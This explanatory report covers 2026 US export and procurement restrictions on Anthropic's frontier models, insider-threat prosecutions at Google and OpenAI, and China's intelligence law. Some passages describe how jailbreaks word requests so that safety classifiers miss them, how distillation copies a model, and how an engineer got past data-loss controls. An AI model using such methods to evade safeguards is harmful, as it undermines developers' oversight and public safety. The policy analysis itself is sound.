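# Insider threats and foreign access as reasons for restricting frontier AI models

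## What is being restricted, and by what legal routes

In 2026 the United States government began to limit who may use or work on frontier models, the most capable commercial AI models, on the ground that people and companies with foreign links might pass them to a rival state. The widest limit came on 12 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff as well as its customers. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report based on a copy of the letter.

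Claude Mythos is a line of Anthropic models with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced the first, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April and kept it off general sale because of that skill. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had by then found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give chosen organisations restricted access to the model, so that they could find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. The programme began with about 50 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that it was opening to about 150 more. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version,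 passes requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with the hacking safeguards lifted. Only the safeguards prevent Fable users from using the hacking skills of Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted on launch day that Anthropic had moved from a handful of trusted users to a public version in less than three months.

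### What a person can take from a model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and the architecture, the design that determines how those numbers work together, can run the model without the developer. A hostile state with the weights of Mythos 5 could use it as much as its computers allowed, retrain it to drop any remaining refusals, and keep it permanently. If Fable 5's weights were stolen, most of its protections would be lost, because a thief would have no reason to use the classifiers and traffic logs that Anthropic relies on heavily. The classifiers are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and the logs hold 30 days of traffic that Anthropic's staff can search for signs of attack.

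Remote access gives a user much less than a copy of the model does. The user sends a request to a model on someone else's computers and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The developer can watch the traffic and close the account, but a hostile state can use the model while the account stays open. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets.

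People with remote access can get more out of a model by jailbreaking it, which means getting it to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse, usually by wording the request so that the classifiers miss it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. The company's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within that margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic classes as minor the bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June, before Lutnick's order. The scale is Anthropic's own, and the company had an obvious interest in how that bypass was classed. It reported on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it had disclosed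 at launch that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a very large number of questions, so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. This doesn't give the copier the stronger model's weights, and the new model need not have any safeguards. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, of doing this to its models on a large scale. Distillation takes so many questions that a developer has some chance of spotting it, whereas a jailbreak may need only a few well-chosen prompts. Fable 5 passes requests that look like part of a distillation effort to a weaker model.

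Restrictions can also cover knowledge of how a developer made the model, such as training methods, source code, experimental results and plans for the next system. A state with its own engineers and chips could use this knowledge to build a model and avoid some expensive mistakes. Knowledge is also the hardest of these things to guard, because people can take it with them in their memory or in a recording of a meeting, and closing their accounts doesn't get it back.

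### Employees, customers and intruders

Public argument about foreign access tends to treat three groups of people as one, although they can access very different things. The June order also grouped them together. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a single instruction that covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

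The term insider threat applies to a company's employees and means the risk that a person with authorised access misuses it. Some of Anthropic's staff work directly with the weights, and many more know things about training that no customer could learn. But the company knows who these people are and has seen their identity documents. It also decides which systems each of them may open and can record what they do there.

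Customers have only remote access. How much the developer knows about them depends on the product. Anthropic selected the organisations in Glasswing, but it may know little more about a Fable 5 subscriber than an email address and a means of payment. An organisation can also have thousands of employees using one account, so the developer may know the customer well but know very little about the actual users. SK Telecom, the South Korean carrier that lost its Glasswing access in June, belongs to this group.

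Intruders and impostors gain access without genuine permission. They include hackers who break into a developer's network, people who open accounts under invented names, and people who take jobs using false papers. An intruder who gets far enough into the network could reach the model's weights. Nationality rules do little against this group because they rely on what people declare or can document, and impostors give false information. Better security and identity checks are the relevant measures.

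An employee can also be an intruder. In October federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen on OpenAI's product team, with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, he was not authorised to enter the room.

### Foreign national, foreign person, foreign tie

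In ordinary use, a "foreign national" is anyone who is not a citizen of the country concerned. The US export law term "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents and protected persons such as refugees, but includes organisations formed outside the United States. "Foreign tie" is a looser term for a link of ownership, business, family, money or duty between a person or company and another state.

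The terms "foreign national", "foreign person" and "foreign tie" can each apply without the other two. For example, a Canadian citizen may have lived in Ohio since childhood, hold a green card, and have no relatives, property or business left in Canada. She is a foreign national, but export law does not count her as a foreign person, and she has no significant foreign tie. A Norwegian shipping firm that deals only with other Norwegians is a foreign person, but it is not a national of any country in the everyday sense and has no link to any state but its own. A US citizen who owns a factory in Shenzhen with his brother has a foreign tie, but he is neither a foreign national nor a foreign person.

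These differences matter because the people officials worry about can differ from the people a rule restricts. Officials mostly fear people whom a rival government could pay, press or persuade, but the June order went by legal status, so it shut out the Norwegian firm and did not affect the part-owner of the factory. Public discussion then confused whom the order covered. Lutnick's licence requirement applied to any "foreign person", which would not include the woman in Ohio, but Anthropic and much of the press spoke of "foreign nationals", which would. Lutnick's own later letter, of 26 June, spoke of "foreign national employees". The distinction made no practical difference at first, because Anthropic could not tell its users apart by either test. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship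 and nationality, and presumes that the order was the reason.

### Four routes for government action

The government has used four legal routes in these disputes, and they differ sharply in what officials must show and who can question it.

Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, the head of the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from procurement if he finds that it poses a significant supply-chain risk, that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Judges review the finding afterwards if the supplier sues. Secretary Pete Hegseth made such a finding about Anthropic on 3 March, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The nationality of Anthropic's staff came up two weeks later, in a court statement by undersecretary Emil Michael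 (the March declaration).

Hegseth had also made a designation under a second statute, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", but a federal court in California set it aside on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 Act on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" its product, in the sense of the Act, by training restrictions into it, and that the Act required no bad motive (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Anthropic then petitioned for a rehearing by the full court (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026), and the government opposed the petition on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Exclusion protects the government as a buyer, but it does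 not stop foreign customers from using the model or foreign engineers from working on it.

An export licence requirement does reach those people. The Commerce Department can impose one on a single company by sending it a private "is-informed" letter. It must first determine that there is an unacceptable risk of diversion, for example to a rival's military intelligence service, but it has to inform only the company and does not need other agencies to agree. The company must then ask permission, and faces criminal and civil penalties if it goes ahead without it. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, had told a House committee that no interagency review preceded the June order and that the law required none. The department had sent such letters before, for instance to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China, but had never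 applied one to remote use of an AI model. Lawyers dispute whether export law covers such use, and one of Anthropic's customers took the question to court on 23 June.

Officials who make an informal request don't have to show evidence to anyone except, perhaps, the company they are asking. The White House told Anthropic to end SK Telecom's access over alleged ties to China, which the carrier denies, and Anthropic complied at once, according to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, a summary of reporting by WIRED. Later that month a developer launched new models only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. The press identified the developer as OpenAI. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under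 which developers show their models to the government before release, and it expressly created no licensing duty. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer question how voluntary such cooperation can be when an export order may follow, and their doubt is reasonable. A request also produces no formal finding, so an excluded customer has very little to appeal against.

Criminal prosecution is the most demanding route, because prosecutors must show a judge probable cause for an arrest and then prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that a named person committed a defined crime. The Alfozan case is the main recent example at an AI company. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. His lawyer says that he will contest the case, and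 OpenAI has found no sign that he took weights, source code or customer data. Prosecution targets one person for what he did and does not restrict his compatriots, but it generally comes after the act, and a conviction does not recover weights or recordings that a foreign state already has.

### Events of 2026

- 27 February: President Trump and Hegseth announce that they will remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain.
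- 3 March: Hegseth issues the formal supply-chain risk designation.
- 17 March: Emil Michael makes the March declaration about Anthropic's foreign employees.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing.
- 2 June: Trump's executive order sets up voluntary review of new models; Anthropic expands Glasswing.
- Early June: SK Telecom joins Glasswing and, days before the June order, loses its access, as James (2026), in *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, reports.
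- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 12 June: Lutnick sends the June order, and Anthropic suspends both models for all users.
- 23 June: Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sues over the order.
- 26 June: Lutnick frees Mythos 5 for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, under a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
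- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models after a review, as Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns to users worldwide.
- 27 August: The California court sets aside one of the two Pentagon designations.
- 25 September: The D.C. Circuit upholds the other.
- 6 October: Anthropic begins to move Glasswing members into a tiered verification programme for security professionals.
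- 9 October: Federal authorities arrest Alfozan, and OpenAI dismisses him the same day.
- 20 November: The D.C. Circuit has still not decided on a rehearing, which Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks likely.
- 25 November: Alfozan is out of custody on bond, according to Combs (2026), in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

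## Insider threat: the term and the documented cases

An insider threat comes from a person who misuses authorised access. An employer or supplier gives the person a badge, a login or a copy of a file for some purpose, and the person then acts against that purpose. The definition doesn't depend on nationality or the involvement of a foreign government, so it covers an American engineer who sells source code to an American competitor. The officials who want to restrict foreign access to frontier models are worried about a much smaller group, insiders who serve a rival state.

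Some official definitions are wider. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also counts harm that insiders cause unintentionally, for example by opening a malicious attachment. Figures that include such carelessness are of little use for judging the risk of spying.

### Hackers, leakers and people who change jobs

An outside hacker starts with no permission. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported assessments by RAND, an American research institute, that hackers working for China and other states might still be able to gain access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic replied that RAND had no access to its systems, according to RMF24's *„NYT”: Hakerzy powiązani z Chinami użyli AI w atakach na systemy USA*, a Polish news report. A company can find it hard to tell a hacker from an insider, because a hacker who logs in with an employee's stolen password leaves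 much the same traces as the employee would.

People who leak to the press misuse their access, so strictly speaking they are insiders too. The main difference is that a journalist publishes the material, so the company soon learns what it has lost, whereas a spy's employer wants the loss to stay secret. The law also protects some leakers who report wrongdoing. But a leak can do as much damage as a theft if the leaker gives away a model's weights. In March 2023 somebody put the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta was sharing with approved researchers, on a public file-sharing network. In January 2024 Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of its older models. Neither model was close to the frontier of 2026, and nobody has shown that a foreign state was behind either leak.

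Ordinary job changes are the hardest thing to distinguish from insider theft, because engineers take what they have learned with them. In general they may use their skill and experience for a new employer, but they may not take files or trade secrets. This distinction was at issue when Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that it had poached staff and stolen source code. Judge Rita Lin wrote before a hearing in February 2026 that she was inclined to dismiss the whole complaint, because xAI had not given enough facts to show that OpenAI itself had acquired or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Skeptical Of XAI's Claims In OpenAI Trade Secrets Suit* (2026). At the hearing she questioned whether xAI had plausibly alleged that OpenAI directed its new recruits to steal anything, as Daily Journal's *Judge signals skepticism toward xAI trade secrets suit against OpenAI* (2026)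 reports. A similar question arises when the other party is a government, because an employee may well have taken something and may also know people in a foreign ministry without the ministry having asked for it.

### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen living in California, appears to be the only employee of a leading AI developer whom an American jury has convicted of stealing AI technology to benefit a foreign state. Google hired him in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs its models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the March 2024 indictment, in which prosecutors alleged that Ding copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers, including the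 system that distributes work among thousands of chips.

According to the indictment, a young Chinese technology company offered Ding a job as chief technology officer three weeks after the first upload. By May 2023 he had founded an AI company, and in November he presented it to investors in Beijing. One of its documents mentioned Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Google did not know about either company. Google had software meant to stop confidential data from leaving its network, but Ding got past it by pasting text into a notes application and uploading the notes as PDFs. In December 2023, while he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

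Google learned of the uploads late, and partly from outside the company. According to the indictment, its investigators questioned Ding in early December 2023 about a new upload he had made from China, and he assured them that he had kept nothing. Google searched its records of his network activity only after it learned, at the end of the month, of his appearance in Beijing. It then found the earlier uploads, about nineteen months after the first one.

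The original indictment had four counts of trade-secret theft and none involving a government. Prosecutors later added counts of economic espionage, and in January 2026 a federal jury convicted Ding on both kinds of charge. Economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. That is a real link to a state, but a looser one than the word "espionage" may suggest. The jury did not need to find that any Chinese official had recruited, paid or instructed Ding, and the published record looks more like that of a man who stole to start a business and hoped for state support.

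Ding took information that would help a company build and run the computers needed to train a model, but he did not take a model itself. He did not need an account with any AI service to take this information, so limiting who may use Google's models would not have stopped him.

Prosecutors have brought a second Google case, against three Silicon Valley engineers. The *Indictment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists one count of conspiracy, twelve of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets and one of obstruction. Prosecutors allege that some of the material, which concerned processor security, reached Iran. They have not proved any of this at trial. Unlike a charge of economic espionage, the theft counts do not require a link to a government. This case too is about chips, not access to a model.

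### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

The charge against Alfozan is narrower than most of the publicity about it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the complaint, which concerns a recorder that OpenAI's staff found on about 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there two days earlier. Security cameras had shown Alfozan near the room on several dates. OpenAI examined the device, identified him as the likely culprit and went to the FBI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*.

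National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports further allegations from the complaint. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, executives' whereabouts and meetings with outside partners. They also say that a chatbot account in his wife's name, which shared several identifiers with his own, contained questions about building and hiding recording equipment. They allege that on 5 October cameras filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television, and that security staff later that day found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended. Some later reports describe the 5 October footage as showing him planting the first recorder. National Herald's version fits the dates better, since OpenAI had found that recorder five days earlier.

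Officials described the arrest as a national security matter from the start. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked it to a global race to superintelligence, and FBI director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. But the complaint contained a single charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries at most five years in prison. It did not establish that the Saudi government had directed or taken part in the alleged bugging.

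The Saudi connection came up mainly in the argument over bail. In October prosecutors asked the court to keep Alfozan in custody, saying he was likely to flee. Besides his contact with the royal family, they cited signs that he was preparing to leave the country, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). They also said that after his arrest a member of the Saudi military bought the tickets on which his wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that he cited the tickets and a Saudi government offer to pay a "possibly limitless" share of the bail. These facts are good evidence that Alfozan might flee but weaker evidence that he was spying, because a government might do the same for a prominent citizen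 in trouble abroad.

A grand jury indicted Alfozan on 27 October, again for interception and not for economic espionage or trade-secret theft, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) notes. In early November District Judge Vince Chhabria questioned whether he should stay in custody if the government had no evidence for a more serious charge. His lawyer, David Rizk, took this up in a new request for release on 20 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), Rizk wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered Saudi agent. He also argued that Alfozan had no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and had given investigators access to his phone. The defence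 presents Alfozan as a tinkerer whose curiosity led him too far.

Prosecutors responded on 23 November, saying they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI during September, and many of these covered what "may be trade secrets". He had sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and kept AI-generated transcripts of some. He appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company.

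Prosecutors also wrote that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was making the recordings. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian account of Financial Times reporting, describes prosecutors' claim that Alfozan communicated in August and September with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry, including the minister, Abdullah Alswaha. Prosecutors also allege that he repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, for details of the company's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Ministry officials had visited OpenAI's offices on 9 September, and he later tried to find out what had been said internally about the visit. At least one of the recordings was of a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government.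 According to Focal News, a member of the royal family with an official role told him in May that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", slang for full agreement.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, and he hosted a round table in San Francisco in September that Alswaha attended. A person in that position would know people in the ministry. It is harder to find an innocent reason for secretly recording and cataloguing dozens of meetings, if prosecutors can prove he did so. But the reported filings include no evidence that he passed a recording to a Saudi contact or that a contact asked for one. The files on Dropbox could be there for sharing or only for storage.

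In the week before the bail hearing, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence of espionage, trade-secret theft or work as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the hearing on 24 November, the prosecutor, Nick Parker, said there were 540 recordings and that investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Theft under the statute requires more than possession, including intent to benefit someone other than the owner. Tse concluded that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

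KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that the government asked the court the next day to put him back in custody, again citing his Saudi contacts, and that a judge was due to hear the motion on 3 December. His lawyer says he has complied with all his release conditions. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more time.

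If the allegations are true, Alfozan took conversations and documents, some of which may be very valuable to a government that was negotiating with OpenAI. No filing so far accuses him of taking a model, and OpenAI has found no sign that he took weights. He has a green card, so a licence rule for foreign persons like the June order would not have applied to him.

### The contractor and Claude Mythos

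In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, unauthorized people gained access to the model through a third-party contractor. *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, records the incident. Software wrote the entry from press reports. The monitor classifies the event as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm, because the reports described no actual harm.

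It is unclear from the entry whether this was an insider case. It was if someone at the contractor knowingly let others in, but it was an intrusion if outsiders exploited a weakness in how the contractor handled its access. Either way, Anthropic had limited Mythos to organisations it picked, and the model still reached other people. Limiting access to a short list is only as effective as the controls at each organisation on the list and at their suppliers.

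Unlike the Google and OpenAI cases, this incident involved access to a restricted frontier model. The users could send it requests, and the entry does not mention anyone copying the weights. No published evidence points to a foreign government. In the cases where prosecutors have pointed to a foreign government or country, the material was chip designs, data-centre technology or recorded meetings. None of these cases is an example of what the June order was meant to prevent, a foreign person using access to a frontier model on behalf of a rival state.

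### Small threat or poor detection

Officials and former officials believe there is much more spying than the court cases show. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July, where former officials testified that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Their testimony is informed opinion about how well the agencies are doing, and it doesn't show how many thefts the agencies have missed.

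Key4biz's *Le trappole sessuali nella Silicon Valley sono un problema anche per Google* summarises, in Italian, figures from a New York Times investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees companies with security clearances, recorded about 2,900 attempts by foreigners to get sensitive information or technology from cleared companies and universities in the 2025 fiscal year, about 7 per cent more than the year before. That figure covers every kind of technology and includes approaches by outsiders as well as those involving insiders. It counts only attempts that somebody noticed, so the rise could come from better reporting.

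A member of Google's security team told the newspaper that suspected "honey traps", in which someone uses friendship or seduction to get secrets, had almost doubled in a year, and that many were aimed at the AI division. In one case, a woman approached an AI engineer in a New York gym and said she came from a Californian town near where he grew up. She turned up again the next day near his hotel. Google learned of this only because he found the coincidences odd and reported her, and it later told him she was very probably a spy. The case shows how spies may look for insiders, and the target's nationality doesn't seem to have mattered.

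On 30 September, the day OpenAI's staff found the recorder, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, wrote to five companies to ask for data on attempts to steal model weights. Reuters noted in its report on the letters that few such thefts are known. Either few have happened or most have stayed secret, and how strongly the lack of known cases supports the first explanation depends on the chance of detection. Suppose ten thefts had happened. If each had an even chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten stayed secret would be about one in a thousand, so a lack of public cases would be good evidence that the ten thefts never happened. If each had only a one in twenty chance of becoming public, all ten would stay secret about 60 per cent of the time, and a lack of public cases would be very weak evidence.

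The Ding case suggests that detection was poor, at least for documents. Google had a system for catching exactly what he did, but it still took nineteen months and news from a Beijing conference to expose him. OpenAI found the recorder within about two days of its being planted, apparently in a routine check. But prosecutors say that Alfozan recorded meetings throughout September, so if they are right, he had been doing it for weeks before anyone noticed. Companies solved both of these cases, and the thefts that stay hidden are likely to be better planned. The public may not hear of a discovered theft either, because the company must first decide to tell the authorities, which may embarrass it, and prosecutors must then decide that a trial is worth the risk of exposing secrets.

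Copying a frontier model's weights should be easier to notice than copying 500 documents, because the weights make a very large file and few employees have any reason to move them. The Trump administration also had strong reasons to publicise a theft of weights by a foreign employee. It spent much of 2026 defending restrictions on Anthropic, and a proven case would have greatly helped its argument. Its intelligence chief and FBI director both commented on an arrest for a wiretapping offence. But intelligence agencies often keep such cases secret to protect their sources. On balance, the record makes frequent thefts of weights by employees look unlikely, though it can't exclude one or two by a capable state. The record doesn't justify the same confidence about training methods, business plans and other knowledge, which an employee can take with much less chance of being noticed.

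The count of attempted thefts that Khanna asked for would not be enough to choose between the explanations. A company that reports no attempts may have faced none or noticed none, and a company that reports fifty may just have the best monitoring. It would be more useful to know how often companies catch thefts they stage themselves. A security team can ask a trusted employee to try to copy something that looks like weights, without warning the people who watch the network, and record whether and how quickly they notice. Twenty such tests would give a rough detection rate, which would help in interpreting the count of real cases.

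The companies and the FBI could also estimate the total number of insider cases by comparing their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If companies found 20 cases and the FBI found 10 through its own sources, a rough estimate of the total would be 20 times 10 divided by the number of cases on both lists. With 8 shared cases the estimate is 25, so few cases have escaped both searches. With one shared case it is 200. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, and if some cases are hard for both to find, the true total would be higher than the estimate. The estimate would still be a better guide than the number of arrests, and the companies and the FBI could publish it without naming any employees.

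## Employees' nationality as evidence of risk: the Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon's argument about Anthropic's staff started from their nationality, whereas prosecutors in the Google and OpenAI cases started from a named employee's actions. In the March declaration, Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, argued that Anthropic posed a greater risk because many of its employees were Chinese nationals, whom Chinese law could oblige to help Chinese intelligence.

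He made the argument during a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. From December, Michael exchanged draft contracts with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

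On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and Trump and Hegseth announced the ban the next day. Michael wrote the risk assessment on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

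### What Michael wrote about the staff

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, and Michael signed the March declaration eight days later to help the government oppose a temporary block on the designation. Much of it concerns his fear that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. He also wrote that Anthropic employs a large number of foreign nationals, many of them from China, to build and support its models, and that this raises the risk from adversaries if those employees comply with China's National Intelligence Law. He accepted that other American AI companies also employ foreigners, but he considered them safer because of their technical and security assurances and because, in his view, their leaders had behaved responsibly.

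Michael gave no figure for Chinese or foreign staff and described no incident involving any of them. His reasoning has five steps:

1. Anthropic employs many Chinese nationals.
2. China's National Intelligence Law can compel them to help its intelligence services.
3. Compelled employees could harm American military systems.
4. Anthropic's safeguards and leadership do not offset this risk, whereas those of its rivals do.
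5. The Pentagon must therefore exclude Anthropic.

The argument about staff seems to have come after the decision it was meant to support. According to Lin, the four-page assessment Michael wrote on 2 March was the government's entire rationale for the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude mid-operation, that the model might "drift" as the company gave it new data, and that it could contain backdoors, hidden ways of controlling it. He said the risk had grown because Anthropic had insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations, turned hostile in the press and questioned how the military had used Claude in one operation. Lin's account of the assessment does not mention foreign staff. The only older document the government offered in support was a contractor's background report of 26 February, in which Lin found no evidence of the risks the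 Pentagon had cited.

Government lawyers later added the March declaration to the official record as a fuller explanation of the Pentagon's thinking at the time. Michael may well have had Anthropic's staff in mind on 2 March. But on 4 March, the day after the designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". The contract was about surveillance and weapons, and signing it would not have changed who worked at Anthropic. If Michael was worried about the employees, he evidently thought the Pentagon could accept the risk.

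### How many Chinese nationals

The claim that Anthropic employs many Chinese nationals is plausible, but company-level figures are not public, according to an article in Just Security. The article cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023.

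That figure is a poor substitute for a count of Chinese nationals. It includes researchers from every country, naturalised Americans and US-born researchers with foreign doctorates, and it excludes AI company employees who are not leading researchers. It is more useful for comparing Anthropic with its rivals. According to the article, Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories have all recruited heavily from this pool, so a large foreign staff does little to set Anthropic apart.

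Lin found that Anthropic had no notice of the reasons for the designation until after it had sued, so it had no chance to tell officials how many Chinese nationals it employed or what work they did. The Pentagon could have asked for this information. The employees' work matters because a Chinese accountant and a Chinese engineer who trains models pose very different risks.

### What the National Intelligence Law requires

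China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they know of that work. The state protects those who help. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect and protect human rights, and uphold the lawful rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Chinese officials cite Article 8 when foreign governments complain about Article 7.

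Scholars disagree about how much Article 7 compels. Soon after the law passed, Murray Scot Tanner, an American specialist on China's security services, argued on Lawfare that it created a positive duty to help with spying. Earlier Chinese laws had mostly concerned citizens' help in defending the state, for example by reporting foreign spies. Article 14 also lets intelligence agencies ask citizens for necessary help, and Tanner thought the drafters had left the limits vague on purpose.

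Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar and founder of the translation site China Law Translate, reads Article 7 more narrowly. Chinese statutes often call on the public to support official work, and the words "in accordance with law" tie the duty to powers that other provisions grant. The law mainly penalizes people who obstruct intelligence officers' lawful work, with penalties starting at a warning or up to fifteen days' detention. On this reading, the law does not oblige a software engineer in California to steal files, although an official could treat a refusal as obstruction.

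Daum also argues that the wording matters less than Western officials suppose, because Chinese authorities can pressure people regardless of the statute. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, made a similar argument in 2019 about the telecoms company Huawei, which had obtained a legal opinion that Chinese law could not force it to install backdoors. Clarke replied that legal limits do little to restrain the Chinese party-state when it cares about the outcome. So even if Michael overstated Article 7, Chinese employees could still be vulnerable to coercion.

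China can't arrest an employee who lives in San Francisco, but it can threaten her parents, seize her flat in Chengdu or stop her from leaving the next time she visits. In a case that went to a Brooklyn jury in 2023, people working for Chinese officials flew an elderly man to New Jersey to press his son, a former official, to return to China.

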